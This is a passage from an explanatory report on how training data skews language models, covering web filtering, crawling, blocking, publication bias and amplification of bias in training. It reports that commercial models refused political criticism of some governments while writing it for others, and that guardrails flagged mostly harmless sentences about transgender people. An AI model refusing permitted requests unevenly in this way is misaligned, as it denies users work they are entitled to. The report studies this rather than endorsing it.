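Developers can try to remove such text. Tilde, a Latvian company, did so for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team first blocked websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of them banned in the EU. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so the team sorted the documents into 200 groups by the words they contained and deleted the groups whose keywords related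 to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The second step selects documents by subject, regardless of what they argue. Deleting a group of documents about the war removes Kremlin talking points, but it also removes any Russian-language reporting that contradicts them. Deleting the LGBT groups likewise removes anything in them that gay Russians wrote about their own lives. The team applied the topic filter only to Russian, so the model learned about these subjects disproportionately from people writing in other languages.

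Whether this filtering adds or removes bias depends on what the corpus is compared with. If the deleted text was mostly false, the filter probably brought the corpus closer to the facts. But compared with what Russian speakers write, it introduced a large skew on the subjects where their views differ most from their neighbours'. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so their results cannot show how the filter changed its answers about the war.

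### Refusing to criticise restrictive governments

A government can also influence a model through the company that makes it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions that a state requires companies to impose, as China's rules on generative AI do. A bias from Chinese-language training text should be strongest when the model answers in Chinese, while a company's restrictions can apply in every language. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers about China were more favourable 99% of the time, in English as well as Chinese. This is at best suggestive evidence of company restrictions, because DeepSeek's training data may also differ from OpenAI's.

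A July 2026 study found a related pattern in models from American companies. The Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models in English for political criticism, such as a pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest. According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not one against Thailand's king.

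The board said it could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. The results fit company rules, or post-training more broadly, somewhat better than they fit biased training data. Developers usually teach models to refuse during post-training, and answers to questions in English should draw less on Thai or Chinese state media than answers to questions in those languages. But English text also contains many reports of people jailed for insulting the Thai king, and a model could learn from these that such a pamphlet is dangerous. Testing the same models before and after post-training would help settle this. The study is evidence that the models treat governments unequally, but not that state media caused this.

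### Publication bias in science

Scientific journals usually favour positive results, which support the hypothesis a study tests, over null results, which do not. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of this publication bias. Daniele Fanelli examined over 4,600 papers from many disciplines and found that the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

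Under the Registered Reports format, a journal agrees to publish a study whatever its results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The odds of a positive result were therefore 24 to 1 in the standard papers and 0.79 to 1 in the Registered Reports. If both groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses with equal care, the usual process would favour positive results by about 30 to 1.

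The true ratio is probably lower. Authors may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, and in standard papers some researchers try several analyses until one gives a positive result. This changes what the papers find as well as which findings are published.

Part of publication bias arises at w₁, the weight for writing, before journals see the results. Annie Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Presumably the researchers expected that journals would not be interested.

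Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure the resulting skew with a "null result gap", which is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and about 36% of a sample of 100 studies replicated, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan estimates gaps of about 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. These figures are rough, as Chauhan says, partly because a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false.

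### Whether models inherit it

Lee and Chauhan both argue that language models inherit this skew, but neither paper demonstrates it. Lee says that the paper has no empirical validation. Chauhan multiplies 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for judging the results, and calculates that an AI system for doing research could enlarge the gap by a factor of 2.18. Chauhan chose these numbers with related research in mind and did not measure them in any such system. The calculation shows how modest biases would compound if they exist. A further worry is that AI-written papers could feed the skew back into the literature.

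Models may not inherit this bias completely, because the literature also reports failures. Lee notes that over 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval, and models can learn such figures from their training text. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, which failed a large replication in 2016. A model trained only on the earlier papers would probably recommend the theory, while one also trained on the replication may not. However, a model could correctly state the failure rate of drugs and still write imaginary abstracts in which nearly every drug works.

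Lee proposes a direct test that would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for each trial's chance of success, and compare the estimates with the results. Lee predicts that models will overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed. But models may have read the results of completed trials during training, so the test would work better with trials that finished after the training data ends. It would also need to compare fields with more and less publication bias, as Lee suggests elsewhere in the paper, because a model could be overoptimistic for other reasons, such as human raters preferring encouraging answers.

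The closest experimental evidence Lee cites comes from chemistry, where Alessandra Toniato and colleagues (2025) found that adding failed reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions. This shows that null results contain information a model can use, but not that models trained without them overestimate how often experiments succeed.

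## How web text is collected and filtered for training

Before a web page becomes training text, a crawler has to copy it and the developers' filters have to keep it. The probabilities of these two events are w₃ and w₄ in the formula for the make-up of a corpus. The filters remove most crawled text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the filtering recipe for RefinedWeb, an open corpus, keeps 13% of a large pool of crawled text, and the stricter recipe for DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1%.

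Several moderate filters applied in sequence can remove most web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) applied filters from the open corpus Dolma 3 to web pages with comment sections. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. About 5.5% of the original pages passed all three.

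### Which pages Common Crawl copies

Most open corpora come from Common Crawl, which cannot copy the whole web. Its crawler has to choose which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. The choice depends mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other sites link to a site. The score of a site v is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The sum runs over every other site u, and d(u, v) is the fewest links needed to get from u to v. Suppose three sites link directly to a local history society's site and another thirty are two links away from it. Together they add 3 × 1 + 30 × ½ = 18 to its score. A site that no other site links to scores zero, however good its pages are.

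*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tests how well a crawler finds the pages developers want when it visits sites in order of centrality. Ostendorff, a researcher at the Common Crawl Foundation, simulated crawls of three million pages that Common Crawl had already copied, limiting each crawl to 10% of them. A page counted as high quality if it scored well on a classifier of the kind developers use to select training text, and Ostendorff ran the test with ten such classifiers. Visiting sites in order of centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them in random order, depending on the classifier. If every site's quality had been known in advance, a crawler could have found 4 to 8 times as many.

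Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .org or .ke) from 422 to 223. Many of these endings belong to countries, so a crawler that relied on centrality and could copy only a limited number of pages might miss some countries' sites almost entirely. Common Crawl's real crawl is less selective than the simulation because on most sites it copies nearly all the pages it knows about.

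Ostendorff estimates that one crawl in 2024 left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. The estimate assumes that the missing pages on each site resemble the ones the crawl copied. Sites ending in .uk were 6% of all sites but held 23% of the missing pages.

Well-linked sites contain different material from obscure ones. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) ranked sites by betweenness, a related measure that is high for sites on many of the shortest routes between other sites. Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn and Wikipedia ranked near the top, while a dance-film company, someone's creative writing and material for a sex education workshop ranked near the bottom. The researchers trained small models on different mixtures of central and peripheral sites. Text from central sites improved scores on symbolic reasoning, while text from peripheral sites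 improved scores on science, facts and common sense. Training on an equal mixture gave an average score of 41.4% across 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for text chosen at random.

Ostendorff proposes that crawlers copy three pages from each site, score them with a quality classifier, then take more from the sites that score well. In simulations, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per page copied as crawling every site to the same depth. But it would also move part of the quality filter from w₄ to w₃. Developers who dislike a filter can currently apply a different one to the raw archive, but they could not recover pages that the crawler never copied. Ostendorff also warns that the method could reduce coverage of languages and regions that the classifiers score poorly.

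### Which sites block crawlers

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, by name, not to copy some or all of the site's pages. Compliance is voluntary, but studies from 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. Sites began to block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in 2023, after the company announced that it would follow robots.txt instructions.

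For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites. About 10.6% of the sites blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. The researchers also found very large differences in blocking among 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning.

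| Rating of news outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The paper also looked beyond news sites, using earlier research that scored about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. Among sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of sites shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of sites shared mostly by Republicans. The paper calls the latter two groups "hyperpartisan". In September 2022, before the rush to block AI companies, balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl at about the same low rate.

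In FineWeb, the share of text from hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Blocking alone could explain the direction and approximate size of this change. If all other text came from balanced sites, and blocking removed 18.5% of that text but only 7% of the hyperpartisan text, the hyperpartisan share would rise from 27.7% to 30.4%.

The close match may be a coincidence, since the blocking rates count websites rather than amounts of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the shift, and partisan sites may have published more. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because the paper reports larger increases elsewhere. Still, the loss of independent state broadcasters from English web data, described in the previous section, is consistent with a shift in the same direction.

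The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, so blocking does not seem to have made the corpus worse in every respect. Blocking also affects developers differently. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have licensing agreements with OpenAI and let its crawler in while blocking others, so OpenAI's corpus may be less skewed than an open one.

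### How a filter decides

Filtering often starts with simple rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules behind C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Its creators dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, every page with fewer than five sentences, and every page to which a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. Even these rules favor some kinds of writing over others, since song lyrics and chat messages often lack full stops.

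C4's creators also used a blocklist, deleting every page that contained a listed word, whatever the context. The list was first made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs. Long pages are more likely to be deleted because they contain more words. The blocklist removed 30 million of C4's 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of its 198 billion tokens (21%). On average, the deleted pages were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

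A perplexity filter compares a page with a sample of text that the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. They train a small language model on the sample and use it to calculate a probability for each of the page's N tokens, given the tokens before it. The page's perplexity is

PP = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Text unlike the sample has a higher perplexity, and the developers drop pages above some limit. "He at home" is a normal sentence in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. But "he" is rarely followed directly by "at" in Wikipedia, so the sentence has a high perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia.

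Developers train a quality classifier on pages they consider good and a random sample of ordinary web pages, which serve as the bad examples. Training gives each word or short phrase a weight, positive if it is more typical of the good pages and negative if it is more typical of the ordinary ones. To score a new page, the classifier adds up the weights of the page's words and phrases to get a total z, then converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

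Suppose the starting value is −1, "was founded in" has a weight of +1.5 and "according to" has a weight of +1. A page that contains both phrases has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. If the page also contains "click here", with a weight of −2, its total falls to −0.5 and its score to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, those two words would remove the page. The classifier cannot check whether anything on the page is true.

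### How the examples define quality

A quality classifier favors pages that resemble the examples of good text it was trained on, so the choice of examples largely determines what the filter keeps. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, as its good examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that few people contribute to these sources. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the biggest suppliers included the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*.

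The choice of good examples affects how much text a filter removes, even if everything else stays the same. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) trained two classifiers in the same way, one with Wikipedia pages as its good examples and one with pages from the open copy of WebText. They ran both on Common Crawl pages that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia version removed about 15% of the sentences, and the WebText version removed about 45%.

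Newer classifiers use different examples. The DCLM classifier's good examples are popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, along with machine-generated instructions and answers. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the developers had a language model rate about half a million passages for educational value and trained a classifier to predict its ratings. They kept text that the classifier scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

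These classifiers can score the same websites very differently. Ostendorff found that the DCLM classifier, which its developers meant for English text, gives websites in other languages a median score of 0.29 and English ones a median of 0.0005. One of Nvidia's classifiers gives English websites higher scores.

None of these scores measures whether a page is accurate. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score enough to pass the filter. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the DCLM classifier passed 42.6% of a collection of deliberately corrupted text but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

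### Why a strict threshold widens a small gap

A small difference in average scores between two groups can become a large difference in the share of each group's pages that survives filtering. Suppose a classifier scores pages in two dialects, A and B, and B makes up 10% of the text before filtering. Scores in both dialects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the average is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The distributions overlap enough that a random page in B outscores a random page in A about a quarter of the time.

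| Threshold | Pages in A kept | Pages in B kept | B's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 84% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 2% | 1.6% |

A page in A is 1.2 times as likely to be kept as a page in B with the loosest threshold, and 7 times as likely with the strictest, although the classifier and the pages are the same. An auditor who reported only the average scores would miss this difference between thresholds.

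Developers set very different classifier thresholds. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduced a corpus of openly licensed text, used a version of the DCLM classifier with an extremely low threshold, only to remove noise. DCLM-Baseline used a far stricter threshold. Its classifier and deduplication together left only about a sixth of the text that had passed the earlier rules.

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each group. For *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model, the developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, so that no language would lose a larger share than another. Within each language, the same cut-off still applied to every dialect.

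### Whose writing the filters remove

Researchers have audited several filters for effects like these, but only ones they could obtain or rebuild. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that many recent ones, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text. The audits may therefore be weak evidence about the filters behind the leading commercial models.

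#### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues obtained a version of C4 without the blocklist and compared it with the official one. They estimated each page's dialect using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English.

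In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those that mentioned "gay".

The blocklist only partly explains why C4 contains so little African American English. According to later counts, its share was 0.11% of pages before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. Most of the scarcity must therefore come from earlier factors, including who writes online and which pages pass the other rules.

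#### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers were useful because students everywhere write about similar topics, and a school's location gives some idea of its students' backgrounds.

School newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores on average, but each effect was small. In a regression on 968 schools, scores were one point higher out of 100 for each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, and for each doubling of local house prices. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

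The subject of an article mattered much more. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so richer schools may have scored higher partly because their students wrote more about national politics. The skew would be just as large in that case, but it would come more from the students' subjects than from their writing style.

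The same study compared the scores with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable news outlets scored no higher than articles from unreliable ones. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than novels and non-fiction.

#### Sixteen filters and African American Language

The C4 blocklist and the GPT-3 filter are old, and most developers now use other kinds of trained classifiers. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They used equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, each rated by a dialect classifier as at least 80% likely to be in its assigned dialect. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores.

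Deas and colleagues also counted texts in this variety across 12 open corpora. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2 (0.18%), whose developers filtered lightly, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu (0.0009%), whose developers filtered heavily. Both corpora come entirely from Common Crawl.

The dialect classifier is the weak point of this study. When three native speakers read texts from C4, they saw features of African American Language in only 31% of those that the classifier rated between 80% and 90% likely to contain it, and in 23% of those rated higher still. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If the web texts in the filter test had the same problem, some filters may have given low scores to junk rather than to a dialect. (The audit of C4 used the same dialect model, so this doubt extends to the 42% figure.)

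A second test used more reliable examples, including transcribed conversations, lyrics and tweets. Most of the filters gave the conversations the highest scores. But this test had no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

A corpus can also represent a dialect badly by including the wrong examples. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts containing features of African American Language were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising. Looser filters would let in more of these texts along with more genuine examples.

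#### Filters and guardrails on mentions of identity

The audits above concern who wrote a text, but filters can also remove text according to whom it is about. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. A guardrail is a separate model that checks users' questions and a model's answers during use, so it affects what users see rather than what is in the corpus.

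| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
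| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning each group. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a similar gap, but the other filters did not. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often.

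Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Because the total leaves out sentences that passed every filter, the true rates must be lower, and the blocklist would remove less than three-quarters of all web text about transgender people. The true gap between groups could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

To check whether the flags were justified, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a film character as "surely a stand-in" for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

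These percentages are a rough guide at best. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are the most likely to be harmless. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the decisions, but two people cannot represent the public. They also read single sentences, whereas a blocklist like C4's deletes whole pages, so a harmless sentence may come from a page the students would have wanted removed. The study does show convincingly that the systems disagree with one another. For instance, Llama-Guard agreed only modestly with the other two guardrails on what was unsafe.

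### What filtering achieves

Developers filter raw web data because it is full of menus, spam, pornography and copies of the same privacy policy, and because models trained on better text usually do better on tests. Badoni and colleagues raised the average score from 41.4% to 43.8% by combining their measure of centrality with the DCLM quality classifier. When Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu in 2024, models trained on it beat those trained on any other open web corpus on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

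Some of the gain may come from filters that select text resembling the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, hid questions from standard tests in a large web corpus and ranked every document with several classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed all the questions from two tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training text. A model trained on it could then score higher partly because it had seen the questions before.

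Strict filtering may also be less necessary than developers assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared standard filters with looser ones and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient". If this result holds for larger models, developers could relax the thresholds that remove most text in a minority dialect without losing much performance.

A 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models produced less toxic text when it was filtered out of their training data, but they also did worse on general tests and at recognising toxic text. A developer who wants a polite chatbot may accept these drawbacks, but one building a content moderation tool probably should not.

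Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how many sentences flagged as harmful by toxicity filters passed their two quality classifiers. The Wikipedia version kept 90.5% of the harmful sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the WebText version kept 69.3% and 55%. Both kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than the rest, and the WebText version raised the harmful share of the text by about a quarter. The test covered only sentences that name well-known people. Many of these sentences probably come from news reports, which a classifier trained on news sites would be likely to keep, even when they quote abuse.

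## Whether training copies a skew or enlarges it

Papers on bias often state that language models amplify the skews in their training data. It would be surprising if training did this in general, because the usual training loss is lowest when a model exactly matches the frequencies in its data.

### Why an ideal model matches its data

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q over the corpus, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that "she" follows a certain passage 70% of the time and "he" follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss on that passage is

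L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 0.7

Exaggerating a skew in the training data makes the loss worse. If 70% of the examples contain one of two options and the model gives that option probability q, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.611 nats at q = 0.7, 0.672 at q = 0.84 and infinite at q = 1.

The same holds for any number of possible tokens. If p(x) is how often token x comes next in the data and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the loss splits into two parts:

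−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q matches p for every token. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces each skew in the data at its original size.

A nearly perfect model must also repeat answers about as often as its data does. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove that the chance of two independent answers to the same prompt matching can differ between model and data by at most the square root of the divergence between them. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a difference of at most 0.1.

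These results apply to the probabilities a model gives the next token after passages like those in its training data. They don't cover cases where software alters those probabilities before picking a token, or where a user's prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

### How temperature sharpens a skew

The software that picks each token usually has a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

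q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities. A 70/30 split becomes 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The table also shows the effect on an 88/12 split, like the one in the invented corpus at the start of this report.

| Temperature | 70/30 split becomes | 88/12 split becomes |
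|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60/40 | 73/27 |
| 1 | 70/30 | 88/12 |
| 0.5 | 84/16 | 98/2 |
| Near 0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Sampling at any temperature below 1 amplifies a skew between two tokens, even if training copied it perfectly. To see what training did, a tester can sample at a temperature of 1 or read the probabilities directly.

Temperature acts on tokens, though, and the most common first word may not begin the most common view. Suppose 60% of texts express one view and open with one of three equally common words, while the 40% that express the other view all open with the same word. Greedy decoding would pick that word every time, so every answer would express the minority view.

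### Learning from too few examples

Training on a small sample can create a skew by chance. If a language uses two words equally often and a model is trained on ten examples, seven may well contain one word and three the other. For another model, trained on a different ten, the split may be reversed. On average these models use the two words equally often, but each one is more lopsided than the language.

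Skobelev and colleagues measured this in September 2026 with an invented language of 1,024 tokens, in which the previous 16 tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. They knew those probabilities exactly and used a small model capable of representing them, so any error had to come from training. They trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes, from 32,000 to a million sequences.

For each model, they calculated a collision ratio, R. This is the chance that two tokens drawn from the model match, divided by the same chance in the language. A ratio above 1 means that the output is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. The average ratio depends on three terms:

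E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2p·b) / C(p)

Here C(p) is the chance of a match in the language, and b is the average model's probabilities minus the true ones, p. The variance measures how much models trained on different samples disagree. Neither the variance nor the squared bias can be negative, so both push towards less varied output. The last term can push either way, and is positive when the average model gives extra probability to tokens that are already common.

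With the smallest samples, the models' output was too varied because their random starting parameters spread probability widely. At most larger sample sizes, it was too uniform. In a second experiment, the researchers used another invented language and first trained the models to favour a few common tokens. These models' output was also too uniform, but the last term never explained more than 31% of the excess.

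Limited data usually makes output less varied. But the ratio measures only how concentrated the output is, so a high ratio does not prove that an existing skew has grown. A model that turned a 70/30 split into 30/70 would have a perfect ratio of 1.

There is better evidence that models underestimate rare patterns. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) also used artificial languages with known probabilities. Its models underestimated the probability of sequences from these languages, especially rare ones, which widens the gap between common and rare expressions. But some of the lost probability went to rare ill-formed sequences, which the models overestimated. Having too few parameters could plausibly make models underestimate rare patterns more, because learning a common pattern lowers the average loss more than learning a rare one. The first experiment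 by Skobelev and colleagues deliberately ruled out this cause.

The same problem can affect small groups of people. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines software that scores the work of students who are still learning English. Training minimises the average error over all students, so a small group has little influence on the result. The paper defines amplification as the gap between groups in the model's scores minus the gap in the training data. For example, if 60% of other students and 40% of English learners have high scores in the training data, and the model gives high scores to 65% and 35%, the amplification is 10 percentage points. Amplification arises when the model wrongly gives high scores more often to other students and wrongly withholds them more often from English learners.

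More data should shrink these errors, and Skobelev and colleagues found that it did when they fine-tuned four small chatbots on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers more often than real people from the same demographic group did, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With more than about 3,000 example answers, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every chatbot on every survey. Smaller amounts could increase the error, as when the chatbot that started closest to 1 saw its ratio rise to 2.22 on one survey before it fell back.

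### From image labels to image generators

The claim that models amplify bias owes much to a study of image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to label what people in photographs were doing and whether each person was a man or a woman. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training images, but only 16% of those the system labelled as cooking in new images. (The paper's abstract describes this as a rise from 33% to 68%, which are the approximate gaps between women's and men's shares.)

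Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Activities with a strong imbalance in the training data averaged 7.2 points. In a second dataset, which linked men and women to objects such as forks and keyboards, the average was 3.6 points.

The system chose the highest-scoring labels for each image, much as greedy decoding does, which could explain the result. Suppose half of the cooking images gave little indication of the person's gender. A system that always chose "woman" for these would cut men's share from 33% to about 16%, even if its underlying probabilities were accurate. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their results fits it. When they adjusted the labels to be closer to the training ratios, amplification on the test images fell by 40%, while accuracy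 fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%. That suggests the adjustment mostly changed labels that were little better than guesses.

Image generators seemed to amplify bias even more. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, with the captioned web images it was trained on. The paper covered 62 occupations and used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Women appeared in about 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones.

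Captions differ from prompts, however, partly because captions more often mention gender when it is unexpected, a pattern called markedness. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated their gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Prompts that leave out gender therefore resemble captions of men more than captions of women. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only about 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

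Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further the generated images were from an even split than the training images were. They then repeated the calculation with captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training captions used | Text used as prompts | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Short test prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | Short test prompts | 8.66 |
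| Those most similar to the prompts | Short test prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar ones without gender words | Short test prompts | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates amplification, because many captions specify which gender to show. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. For the prompt "A portrait photo of", it was still 8.72 points after both adjustments to the captions, so some amplification remained unexplained.

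This changes the explanation for the skew, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a man nine times in ten. The generator mostly copied a pattern in its data. That pattern arose because caption writers leave out certain information, and ordinary prompts leave out the same information.

A similar test for a language model would compare the probabilities it assigns to continuations of particular passages with how often those continuations follow the same passages in its training corpus. The test should use the base model, because later training can also enlarge a skew. Few studies meet these conditions, and Shwartz and Choi's test of reporting bias did not.

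### Comparing models with people

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, July 2026) argues that models amplify human biases and that cleaner training data would not solve the problem. It says that studies typically find effects "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it", and cites five studies, none of which measures the bias in a model's training data.

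Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that an automated classifier labeled 99% of Stable Diffusion's images of software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. This is a large bias relative to the workforce, but the training images may have had much the same skew.

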